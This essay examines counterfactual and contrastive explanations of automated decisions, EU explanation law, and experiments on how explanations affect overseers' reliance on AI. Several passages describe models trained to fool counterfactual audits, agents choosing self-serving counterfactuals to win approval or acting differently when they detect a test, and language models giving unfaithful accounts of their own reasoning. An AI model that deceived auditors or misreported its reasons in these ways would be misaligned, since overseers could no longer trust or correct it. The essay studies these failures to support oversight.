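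In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted the applicant to be able to understand the refusal, contest it and see what to change next time. The bank can provide this information without describing how its model works internally, which may involve millions of variables, because a counterfactual only relates inputs to outputs.

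### The nearest input with a different result

Many changes would reverse a refusal, including absurd ones such as earning a million pounds, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Call the original input *a*, the new input *b*, the model *f* and the desired output *t*. Their method searches for the *b* that solves

min over *b*, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*b*) − *t*)² + *d*(*a*, *b*)

The first term measures how far the model's output for the new input, *b*, is from the desired output, *t*. The second, *d*, measures how far *b* is from the original input. The program adjusts *b* to make the total as small as it can, then raises λ, which gives the first term more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to *t*. The model does not change. A search like this can settle on an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from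 several random starting points and keep the best result.

The answer depends heavily on how *d* measures distance. As a first choice, they suggest

*d*(*a*, *b*) = sum over all features *k* of |*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a value of feature *k* and that feature's median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people's values for that feature vary a lot. Adding up absolute changes rather than squared ones favours answers that alter only a few features, and such answers are easier to read.

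Wachter and colleagues tried three measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student's predicted grade to be average. The table shows the answers for one white student whose predicted grade was below average.

| | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam |
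|---|---|---|
| The student's actual record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

With the first measure, the recommended change is to raise the grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the other two, it is to get a much better exam result. The student and the network are the same in every row, so the difference comes only from the distance measure.

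The test also showed that the network had learned to rate black students lower, which its owner might not have disclosed. For both black students among the examples, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score, while no white student's counterfactual changed their race. The counterfactuals revealed this without anyone having to examine the network's 941 weights.

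### Several correct answers

Even a simple rule has many counterfactuals. Suppose the database agent calls the engineer whenever 2*x* + *y* reaches 10, where *x* is the average query time in seconds and *y* is the percentage of orders that fail. On the night in question, *x* is 3 and *y* is 2, so the total is 8 and the agent doesn't call. It would have called if queries had taken 4 seconds, if 4 percent of orders had failed, or if queries had taken 3.5 seconds and 3 percent of orders had failed.

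Which of these is nearest depends on the units. With query time in seconds and failed orders in percentage points, *x* has to rise by 1 and *y* by 2, so the change in query time is smaller. With the same rule and the same night, but query time in milliseconds, the query time has to rise by 1,000, so the change in failed orders is much smaller.

Dividing by the MAD removes the effect of units, but the answer then depends on the data. If query times in the shop's records typically differ from their median by a quarter of a second and failure rates by two points, the distances are 1/0.25 = 4 for query time and 2/2 = 1 for failed orders, so the report would mention failed orders. In another shop, where query times typically differ by two seconds and failure rates by half a point, the distances are 0.5 and 4, and an agent with the same rule would mention query time.

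The choice between absolute and squared changes also affects which factors the report mentions. In the original units, raising *x* by 0.8 and *y* by 0.4 gives the smallest sum of squares, 0.8, compared with 1 for raising *x* alone. With absolute changes, the same combination gives a sum of 1.2 and raising *x* alone still gives 1, so the report would mention only *x*.

Real lenders face the same difficulty. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine a lender in whose data an extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor in whose data it is equivalent to $10,000. The two could give the same applicant different advice, and neither scale necessarily reflects how much effort or time the changes would take the applicant.

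One response is to give several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommended this, and Mothilal and colleagues built it into DiCE, a widely used program that generates a set of counterfactuals and measures how much they differ from one another. For an overseer, a varied set is much more informative than a single answer. If the agent reports that either 4-second queries or 4 percent failed orders would have led it to call, the overseer learns that one factor can make up for the other. An overseer who also knows that the rule is a simple weighted sum can recover the rule exactly by drawing a straight line through those two points.

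Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders may resist providing a large and varied set of counterfactuals, because it would eventually reveal the whole model. This commercial objection has little force when the overseer works for the company that runs the agent. Length is a more serious problem for the overseer. An agent that weighs 20 factors has 20 possible single changes and 190 pairs, so somebody still has to choose which ones the overseer reads.

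### What counterfactual advice takes for granted

The choice of scale is one of four hidden assumptions that Barocas and colleagues identify. Another is that a person can act to change each feature without changing anything else. An applicant told that a higher income would help might take a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment to zero and leads to another refusal. The explanation was correct, but it didn't mention what the applicant had to keep constant. Similarly, in the database example, fewer orders would probably also have meant faster queries, so "the same night with fewer orders" may describe a night that could never happen.

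They also point out that people have aims the model doesn't include. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance is unlikely to stay just because a lender values long employment. A company might find that cancelling its sales makes the agent call the engineer more often, but it would hardly want to cancel them for that reason.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, responds to each feature in a consistent direction and chooses between only two outcomes. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so advice can go out of date before the applicant has followed it. Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. A model might also favour people who have been in a job for two to four years and reject those who have stayed for five, so an applicant who overshoots the target could end up worse off.

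The assumption of two outcomes matters especially for oversight, because most agents choose among more than two actions. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who learns how to qualify for a loan but doesn't realise that the advice concerns a loan at a high interest rate. She may conclude that no better rate is available. A report that reads "if the repair in place had cost less than 30, I would have chosen it" can mislead an overseer in the same way. It describes what would have moved the agent from option A to option C, so the overseer could easily take C for the only alternative and overlook D.

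Whoever picks the counterfactual can choose one that benefits them. A lender could truthfully describe how to get whichever interest rate earns it the most. Similarly, an agent that wanted approval could report the change that made its choice look most robust, such as "I would still have switched unless the standby copy had been three days out of date."

United States credit law uses a different kind of explanation, which Barocas and colleagues call principal reasons. A lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average, either for all applicants or for those who barely passed. This tends to identify the applicant's worst weaknesses. A counterfactual search finds the easiest remedy instead, which can hide the factor that most affected the decision, especially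 if the applicant can't change it. Race appeared in the law school test only because the search treated it like any other feature. Designers who want useful advice often limit the search to things people can change, which would remove race from the explanation even though it still affected the grade.

A search for practical changes will also leave out the agent's training, because no overseer can change it during an outage. Overseers deciding whether to keep using the agent need the principal reasons, while those who only want a different decision next time can use the counterfactual.

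### Models that deceive the search

The explanations so far have been accurate but partial. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a model's owner can also train the model so that a standard search for counterfactuals gives a misleading picture of it. They imagine an owner who wants to favour men and an auditor who checks for discrimination by comparing the changes that men and women who were refused loans would need to get one. If the changes are about the same size, the auditor concludes that the model treats men and women equally.

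The owner trains the model and a tiny alteration to the inputs together, so that the model predicts accurately and the auditor's search finds equally distant counterfactuals for both groups. The owner also trains them so that the search finds a much closer counterfactual when the alteration is made to a man's application. In one example, the alteration adds half a year to the man's age. The owner can then give favoured applicants an easy route to a loan without failing the audit.

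This works because the search moves downhill from its starting point until it settles in a valley. The owner shapes the landscape so that a search from a real application settles in a distant valley, while a search from a slightly altered application settles in a close one. The auditor's search starts from the real application, so it misses the close valley even though it exists.

Slack and colleagues tested four search methods, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, on data about German loans and about violent crime in American communities. The largest drop came from using the method of Wachter and colleagues on the crime data. Before the alteration, the average distance to a "low risk" prediction was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. After it, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. In the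 other combinations of method and data, it fell to between roughly a quarter and a half of its original value. The manipulated models lost at most 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and two of the eight were slightly more accurate than the normal model, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) extends the warning to feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to a result. Slack and colleagues also cite work by Aïvodji and colleagues on fairwashing, the use of a model's explanations to make an unfair model appear fair.

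Slack and colleagues tried three defences on the crime data. Adding random noise to the starting point of the search cut the hidden advantage to a factor of 1.2, nearly eliminating it, but the model's accuracy fell to 75 percent. Letting the search use fewer features also helped and reduced accuracy only slightly. Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size weakened the manipulation but lowered accuracy from 80 to 72 percent. The attack also assumes that the owner knows which search method the auditor will use, so an auditor could keep the method private. Slack and colleagues call for methods guaranteed to find the best answer, which would address the underlying weakness that a search can settle on a distant counterfactual when a nearer one exists.

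The auditor in the experiment tested the model only on the exact applications in the file, and a change of half a year would have exposed the scheme. An overseer who checks a database agent's reported counterfactual should therefore also try a few inputs close to the original, even without suspecting anything so elaborate. If the agent gives a very different account of a nearly identical night, its report on the real night deserves little trust.

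### What a language model knows about its own decisions

Miller's work on explanation assumes that an agent is certain of the causes of its own decisions and only has to choose which ones to mention. This is nearly true of an agent with a goal tree, but a language model has no such tree to read its reasons from. It generates the explanation as text, just as it generated the decision, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

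Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether language models can state correct counterfactuals about themselves. Seven models used two to four features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers gave each model every possible combination of feature values, at least 1,600 per task, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that the model would have given the opposite answer. They checked each altered case by submitting it in a new conversation, where the earlier answer could not influence the model.

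They ran the test twice, first asking for any change that would reverse the prediction and then for the smallest one.

| | Asked for any change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that reversed the prediction (income task, average of all models) | 97% | 36% |
| Changes that were exactly the smallest possible (average of all models and tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot when the change worked (o3, income task, as a share of the full range) | 16% | 2% |

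When the models were free to choose any change, they mostly gave correct but useless answers. When OpenAI's o3 was asked what would have made it value a house at more than $1.5 million, 46 percent of the time it proposed the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That reveals almost nothing about how much a house would have to change for o3 to value it above $1.5 million. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small and wrongly claimed that it would have reversed their prediction.

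Mayne and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the models' failures. Twenty wordings of each request made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B, one of the seven models. The line between its answers was also stable enough to locate. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times, 91 percent of the changes that had originally failed still failed under every version. The models could also reliably calculate the measure of distance. The most likely remaining explanation is that they are poor at predicting their own answers.

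The models may still have been right about which features mattered. A model that says a bigger house would have been worth more has the right feature and direction, and is wrong only about the amount. But overseers often need the amount. If the database agent says it would have called the engineer at 3 percent failed orders, but would really have waited until 8 percent, the overseer will wrongly expect a call when the failure rate is between those levels.

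The study tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, which much newer models have since replaced. The newer models may do better, but in the study neither the more capable models nor those that reasoned at length before answering had a clear advantage. Better performance on other tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at describing itself.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers is not necessarily a better guide. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) cites a paper on unfaithful explanations in such reasoning, "Language models don't always say what they think". The database agent could write three careful paragraphs about the manager's wish to keep the shop open and then do what its training had made likely anyway. The paragraphs would look the same whether or not they had affected the choice.

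An agent could propose a counterfactual, test it on a fresh copy of itself rather than rely on self-knowledge, and report it only if the decision changed. The replanning system of Krarup and colleagues similarly answers a question about a plan by making a new one. A language-model agent that tested its counterfactuals would be reporting the result of an experiment that the overseer could repeat.

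### Changing the cited reason and rerunning the decision

The same procedure can test an ordinary reason, even one that the agent did not phrase as a counterfactual. Suppose the agent reports that it switched to the standby copy rather than calling the engineer because the manager had asked it to put staying open ahead of small savings. The overseer, or a program working for them, would take these steps:

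1. Restore everything the agent had in front of it when it decided, including its instructions, the logs and its list of tools.
2. Change the cited reason and nothing else, for example by replacing the manager's message with one that puts savings first.
3. Give this version to a fresh copy of the agent that has not seen the original decision.
4. Repeat the run many times, with and without the change, and compare how often the agent switches.

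The repetition is necessary because language models' answers are usually somewhat random. If the agent switches in 19 of 20 runs with the original message and in 4 of 20 with the new one, the message clearly matters. If the figures are 14 and 11, the difference could easily be chance. Close decisions need the most runs because the agent's choice is least stable in those cases.

A reason can fail this test and still have contributed to the decision. Removing one of the two standby copies would not stop the switch, but the agent still needed at least one. Testers can catch such cases by changing reasons in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, as it did with counterfactuals.

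A stated reason can also pass the test without being the real one. The manager's message might have mentioned that the engineer was unwell, and replacing the message would remove that detail too. The agent might then call the engineer more often for a reason unrelated to savings. Testers can reduce this risk by changing as few words as possible and making a second change of similar size that should have no effect.

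Some changes cannot be made on their own. If the tester deletes the sale from the agent's notes but leaves the tripled orders in the logs, the agent faces a contradiction it would never meet in practice, and its response may have little to do with its decision on the original night. The rerun must also be a simulation, since the tester cannot break the shop's real database again. An agent that recognized the simulation might call for help more readily than in a real outage, and it would then pass the test much as Slack and colleagues' models passed their audit.

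For an overseer, the test's most important limit is that it examines only the reasons someone thinks to change. An agent could cite the manager's message, which did matter, and leave out its trained reluctance to ask for help, which mattered more, and the cited reason would still pass every time. Changing the inputs can't remove the agent's training, but a tester could give the same inputs from that night to an agent with different training and see whether it calls.

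Reruns can still reveal something about options the report never mentioned. A tester could make the outage gradually worse, or the engineer's help gradually cheaper, until the agent calls the engineer. If it never calls, even when calling is free and every repair is risky, the overseer learns that the agent does not treat D as a real option. This test works only if the tester already knows about D.

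### What European law requires

Some people in the European Union already have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no such binding right. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, an introductory passage without legal force. Its binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and lawyers disagreed for years about how much that covered.

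The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled part of the argument in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low. The firm that produced the score told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court decided that this was not enough, and a second court had to determine what the firm must disclose. An expert recommended giving her the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also recommended showing her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the firm told her.

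The CJEU interpreted the law differently. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not sufficiently concise or intelligible. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

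The Court suggested counterfactuals as one suitable method but did not require them. The words "actually applied" set a stricter standard. A persuasive justification that played no part in the score would not meet it, and neither, on the face of it, would a language model's guess about its own reasons. The ruling also requires a firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Companies could copy this arrangement for agents by letting an auditor inspect material they don't want to put in a report.

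The right belongs to the person the decision is about, and it covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, so it does not help someone overseeing a failing database. It may not apply to a loan decision either if a human has genuinely reviewed it, although approving whatever the agent proposes is unlikely to count as review.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The article covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

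The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, delayed much of the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so that delay does not appear to cover it, and its original starting date of 2 August 2026 would still stand. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the Article 86 right before December 2027.

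Once the right takes full effect, the duty to explain will fall on the organisation that uses the system. An overseer who approves an agent's loan decisions may then have to explain them to the applicants. If the overseer has read only the agent's report, they can pass on only the reasons it contains.

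## Testing whether these explanations improve people's decisions

A decision report should help overseers approve good plans and stop bad ones. Researchers have run many experiments on contrastive and selective explanations, but they often measured something else. Some asked people which explanation they preferred or how much they trusted the system. Others tested what people had learned by having them make new decisions without help. Fewer counted how often people decided correctly with the explanation in front of them.

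These outcomes can move in different directions. An overseer who likes a report, for example, may trust the agent more and so approve a bad plan. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, refusing a good suggestion and accepting a bad one. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept any suggestion, they will refuse fewer good suggestions but accept more bad ones. An experiment is therefore most useful for oversight if it counts these mistakes separately.

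### Which explanations people prefer

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 survey of 698 people in the United States. Each participant read about one automated decision, such as a bank refusing Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, a loan to renovate her home, and then ranked six explanations of it. A "complete" explanation listed every factor, and another gave a counterfactual. One contrastive explanation compared the person with someone who had the opposite outcome, and a second compared the person's current and earlier situations. The last two described other people with the same outcome, one briefly and one in detail.

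Participants preferred complete explanations to every other style and rated them highest for trust, usefulness and sufficient detail. They found it harder to pick out the important information in a complete explanation, but still rated complete explanations highest for helping them understand the decision.

The ranking varied with the situation. People whose loan application had failed liked the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant best. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the usual snow-free journey did about as well as the complete explanation. This seems to conflict with Ahn and colleagues' statement in their discussion that contrastive explanations were less effective in urgent situations, so the results for individual scenarios need some caution.

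The participants' comments are a further reason not to design reports around what people prefer. In 135 responses, people justified their ranking by pointing to a particular factor, often one they already believed was important. One participant considered unemployment so critical to a loan that no other reason mattered. Participants did this less often with medical decisions, which they knew less about. An overseer who already blames the sale for the database failure might prefer a report that mentions the sale, whether or not it was the main cause. Nobody in the survey had to detect a mistake, and participants were told that the AI was reliable and accurate.

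Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which tested explanations from his goal-tree algorithm, also found mixed preferences. He analysed responses from 104 participants, who compared full and contrastive explanations of six actions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive version for two actions and the full version for two others, with no significant preference for the remaining two.

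The wording of the explanations suggests why. When the robot mixed ingredients by hand, the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I do not have a mixer". The full version added that the robot wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which everyone knew. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation mentioned only that the robot had one. The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, and Winikoff suggests that participants may not have thought of that alternative. Most preferred the full version, which also mentioned that the first side was ready. They also preferred the full explanation of the drone's flight to the charging station, where the contrastive filter had removed the low battery.

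### Trust and confidence

Before stating these preferences, Winikoff's participants read about the robot's and drone's actions, one scenario at a time. One group also read full explanations, another read contrastive explanations, and a third read none. They rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale. With contrastive explanations, the median ratings were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, the medians were significantly lower for both systems, between 3 and 3.17. With no explanation, they were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

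Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. For two of the robot's actions, people who read contrastive explanations were more confident that it had than people who read full ones. For the pancake flip and the drone's flight to the charger, people who read full explanations were less confident than people who read none. Participants preferred the full explanation for both the flip and the flight, so people can prefer an explanation that leaves them with more doubts.

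Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. The drone explanation may also have confused people, because it gave a lack of new requests as a reason even though the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer. Lower confidence isn't necessarily a bad result, since someone might reasonably question a drone that flies away from a rescuer who needs guidance.

The experiment can't show whether such doubts help, because every action was sensible and the paper treats the system as trustworthy. Greater trust was therefore justified, but contrastive explanations might have raised trust just as much in a system that was making mistakes. Suppose the robot had flipped the pancake while the first side was still raw. "Because I have a spatula" would still have been true, but an overseer couldn't have detected the problem from it. The full explanation would have had to either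 omit the claim that the first side was ready or include it, in which case someone could have checked and found it was false.

Trust also depends partly on the person. People who trusted technology in general gave both systems higher ratings, with correlations of .52 for the robot and .38 for the drone. The analysis excluded 27 of the 131 people who passed the attention checks because their answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. This may have removed careless answers, but it also made the sample depend on answers about trust, the outcome under study.

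Some earlier experiments came closer to measuring decisions. Winikoff cites work on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but people who read them were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Investigators need that skill after an accident, but an overseer approving a plan has to find the fault beforehand.

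### What people learn

Explanations could also help by gradually increasing overseers' knowledge. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system to do this. They imagine a clinician who has Medication B in mind when a program recommends Medication A. A one-sided explanation lists only the reasons for A. A contrastive one might compare A with B, which works faster but is more likely to interact with the patient's other drugs.

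Their system has four parts:

1. A task model recommends an option, which is the fact.
2. A model of human choices predicts what a typical person would choose, and this becomes the foil.
3. A contrast module finds the respects in which the two options differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4 in this study, turns the differences into a short text and fills in background facts the reader may lack.

The test task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, likes indoor group activities and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates and predicts that many people would choose resistance training. According to its explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility.

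The contrast module finds these points with simple arithmetic. For a person *x* and an exercise *y*, the number *g*ₖ(*x*, *y*) measures how well the exercise fits the person on feature *k*, such as flexibility or intensity. Each feature has a weight *w*ₖ, which the researchers learned from the rankings of an expert in human movement. The difference on that feature is

*w*ₖ × (*g*ₖ(*x*, fact) − *g*ₖ(*x*, foil))

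A positive result favours the fact and a negative one favours the foil. The explanation omits features where the result is zero. The model of human choices uses the same features but different weights, learned from laypeople's answers. It therefore predicts that people will overvalue some features and undervalue others.

Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 628 participants, randomly assigned to five groups. One group had no AI and another saw one-sided explanations. The other three saw contrastive explanations in which the foil was predicted by the system, picked at random, or taken from the participant's own initial choice. Everyone first chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 with or without the AI, depending on their group, and finally for another five without help. The measure of learning was the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first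 five.

| Group | Correct on later tasks without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own foil | 43% | 59% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), or about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. One-sided explanations did not significantly improve learning compared with no AI. These results are good evidence that the content of an explanation can affect what people learn, at least over a single session.

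The evidence that the foil must be a good prediction is weaker. Predicted foils outperformed random ones by 0.26 standard deviations, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The researchers note that even a random exercise was a fairly reasonable suggestion in this task. A random foil for a failing database could be absurd, such as deleting every customer's account, and the overseer would learn little from the comparison.

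More surprisingly, using the participant's own choice as the foil did not significantly improve learning compared with one-sided explanations, even though a predicted foil is only a guess at that choice. Learning also didn't differ significantly between the participant's own foil and a predicted one, so the study does not show which is better for teaching. People whose own choice was criticised felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil before deciding. An overseer who has to name a foil first might therefore stop doing so, even if the answers are useful.

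How competent people felt was uncorrelated with how much they learned. The benefit also varied between people. In the group with predicted foils, those who scored high on a test of willingness to consider opposing views got 52 percent of the later tasks right, compared with 42 percent for those who scored low.

An overseer who learns from one report why standby copies sometimes fail will be better at judging the next plan. But participants in this study practised the same kind of decision 14 times in a row, and outages are rarer and more varied. The explanations also used true facts and an expert's weights. Buçinca and colleagues warn that explanations which teach well could spread misinformation if they were wrong, and recommend showing them only when the AI is highly confident. This precaution protects people only if the AI's confidence is justified. If the agent were more skilled than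 any available expert, it would also be hard to find someone who could supply the weights or check what the explanations teach.

### Accuracy and overreliance

Contrastive explanations did not make people in the exercise study more accurate while they had the AI's help. They chose correctly 56 percent of the time with predicted foils, 57 percent with their own foils and 58 percent with one-sided explanations. Neither contrastive result differed significantly from the one-sided result. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as learning without a sacrifice in accuracy. That summarizes the averages fairly, but the confidence interval for predicted foils runs from a loss of 0.39 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10, so a modest loss is still possible.

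The AI was wrong on four of the 14 tasks. On those tasks, people with any form of AI help chose the right exercise only 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without it. The overall accuracy of people with help was 56 percent, which implies that they were right on about 73 percent of the other ten tasks. They accepted roughly 73 percent of the good suggestions and between 54 and 59 percent of the bad ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart, which an overseer needs to do. Always accepting the AI's suggestion would have scored 71 percent, better than the average participant.

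The foils help explain why contrastive explanations didn't reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the system recommended the most popular wrong answer and compared it with the next most popular wrong answer. The explanation could then give true reasons for preferring a poor option to an even worse one. In the database example, this is like explaining why A is better than B when D is better than both. Buçinca and colleagues note that other researchers had reduced overreliance in some situations by showing people a second suggestion, and that their own result might change if the foil were better than the fact.

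Participants who entered their own choice first were more likely to see the right option compared with the AI's choice. Earlier studies had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but here it made no difference. When the AI was wrong, participants who had chosen correctly read an explanation arguing that its answer was better than theirs, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this direct criticism was persuasive. Naming a good foil therefore doesn't fully protect an overseer from wrong advice if the agent then argues against that foil.

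In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got better results by changing which reasons people noticed. Participants used a language model, deliberately trained on only 200 examples, to help them judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The software highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. A smaller program then predicted which of those words a person would consider relevant and greyed out the rest, so words such as "this" and "to" no longer stood out.

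In the first experiment, with 118 people, one group trained the smaller program by listing important words, and another by judging words the model had highlighted. Selection had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance, with a slight trend towards worse decisions among people who listed words. They listed only 11 different words on average, mostly positive ones, while people who judged highlighted words identified 52. The program trained on their lists sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best".

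The second experiment used the pooled judgments of people from the first. Among its 161 participants, those who saw a random selection of reviews did much better when the software greyed out irrelevant words. The model was right about half the reviews.

| | All influential words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
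| Agreed with the model when it was right | 94% | 95% |

The last row follows from the other figures Lai and colleagues report. It shows that people became better at rejecting wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones, which is what an overseer needs. However, other participants, who saw the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment, did not benefit. Their results differed slightly in the opposite direction, but not significantly. Mistakes on the fixed set had been concentrated in two reviews, so the random selection is probably the better test, but the effect depends on which reviews people see.

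Participants felt they understood the model better with selective explanations even when their decisions did not improve. A company that tested its reports only by asking overseers whether they understood them could therefore wrongly conclude that a change had improved the overseers' decisions.

The improvement probably came from people's own knowledge of the task. Most fluent readers know which words show whether a review is positive. In cases where the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9 to 43.5 percent when the software followed people's judgment. An overseer who knows less than a database agent might consider a crucial log entry irrelevant. The overseer could still see the entry if it were greyed out, but a short report would omit it. Lai and colleagues also note that people rarely explain things to help listeners find flaws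 in the speaker's reasoning, so imitating human explanations may not serve that purpose.

Presenting arguments for every answer is another way to reduce overreliance. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied 80 people who checked factual claims using either a search engine or explanations from a language model. People relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Having the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with the search engine.

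That format leaves no option out, because a claim in this task is either true or false. It is closer to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, than to a report that compares one plan with a single foil. Le and colleagues got a similar result by showing evidence on all three possible house prices. A database report in this format would have to argue for all four options. Si and colleagues also caution against replacing the original passages with a model's explanations when mistakes could be serious. For an overseer, following that advice would mean still reading at least some of the logs.

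Later work gives little reason to think that the greater fluency of language models since 2023 has solved the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people a prediction alone with showing them a persuasive or narrative explanation written by a language model. People followed the AI more often when they read an explanation, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Contrastive explanations, which the study did not test, might have a different effect, but the result shows that people can rely on an AI more without making better decisions.

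Benk and Miller saw a similar effect when they added explanations to recommendations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as trust and confidence, because the effect of AI support depends on the task. It also describes a study that shows participants the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages, which lets researchers see whether the explanation improves on the prediction alone or only makes people more confident in a decision they have already made.

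### Overseers who know less and see fewer options

Of these experiments, the exercise study comes closest to the overseer's situation, because its simulated AI was right 71 percent of the time and people alone were right only about 30 percent of the time. But participants still chose from a menu of seven exercises. In the other studies that measured decisions, people chose between two or three answers, or judged whether a theme was present. None of these studies tested whether a contrastive report helps people who must think of the best option themselves.

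These studies also didn't test people with an agent whose plans are too complicated for them to check. Buçinca and colleagues designed their AI to make mistakes that people commonly make, which may have made its wrong suggestions more convincing. A more capable agent might make different mistakes, some easier to spot and others nearly impossible to spot. The exercise AI also had nothing to gain from approval, and the participants were laypeople on a paid survey site. The researchers report that experts often rely on AI much as non-experts do, but they don't know whether experts would learn from it in the same way.

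An experiment could test these conditions. Participants would oversee agents working on problems that the participants could not solve alone but whose answers the researchers knew, such as repairing simulated databases. Each participant would see a proposed repair with no explanation, a one-sided explanation, a comparison with a worse option, or a comparison with the strongest alternative. Participants would not be given a menu of options, but they could approve the repair, refuse it or ask the agent what else it could do. The proposed repair would be the best one in only some cases. The results would show whether a comparison between A and B makes people less likely to ask about D.

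Researchers would have to report approval rates for good and bad plans separately, especially for capable agents. Suppose an agent proposes 900 good plans and 100 bad ones. Without explanations, an overseer approves 80 percent of the good plans and 40 percent of the bad ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90 and 60 percent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans refused | 180 | 90 |
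| Bad plans approved | 40 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 85% |

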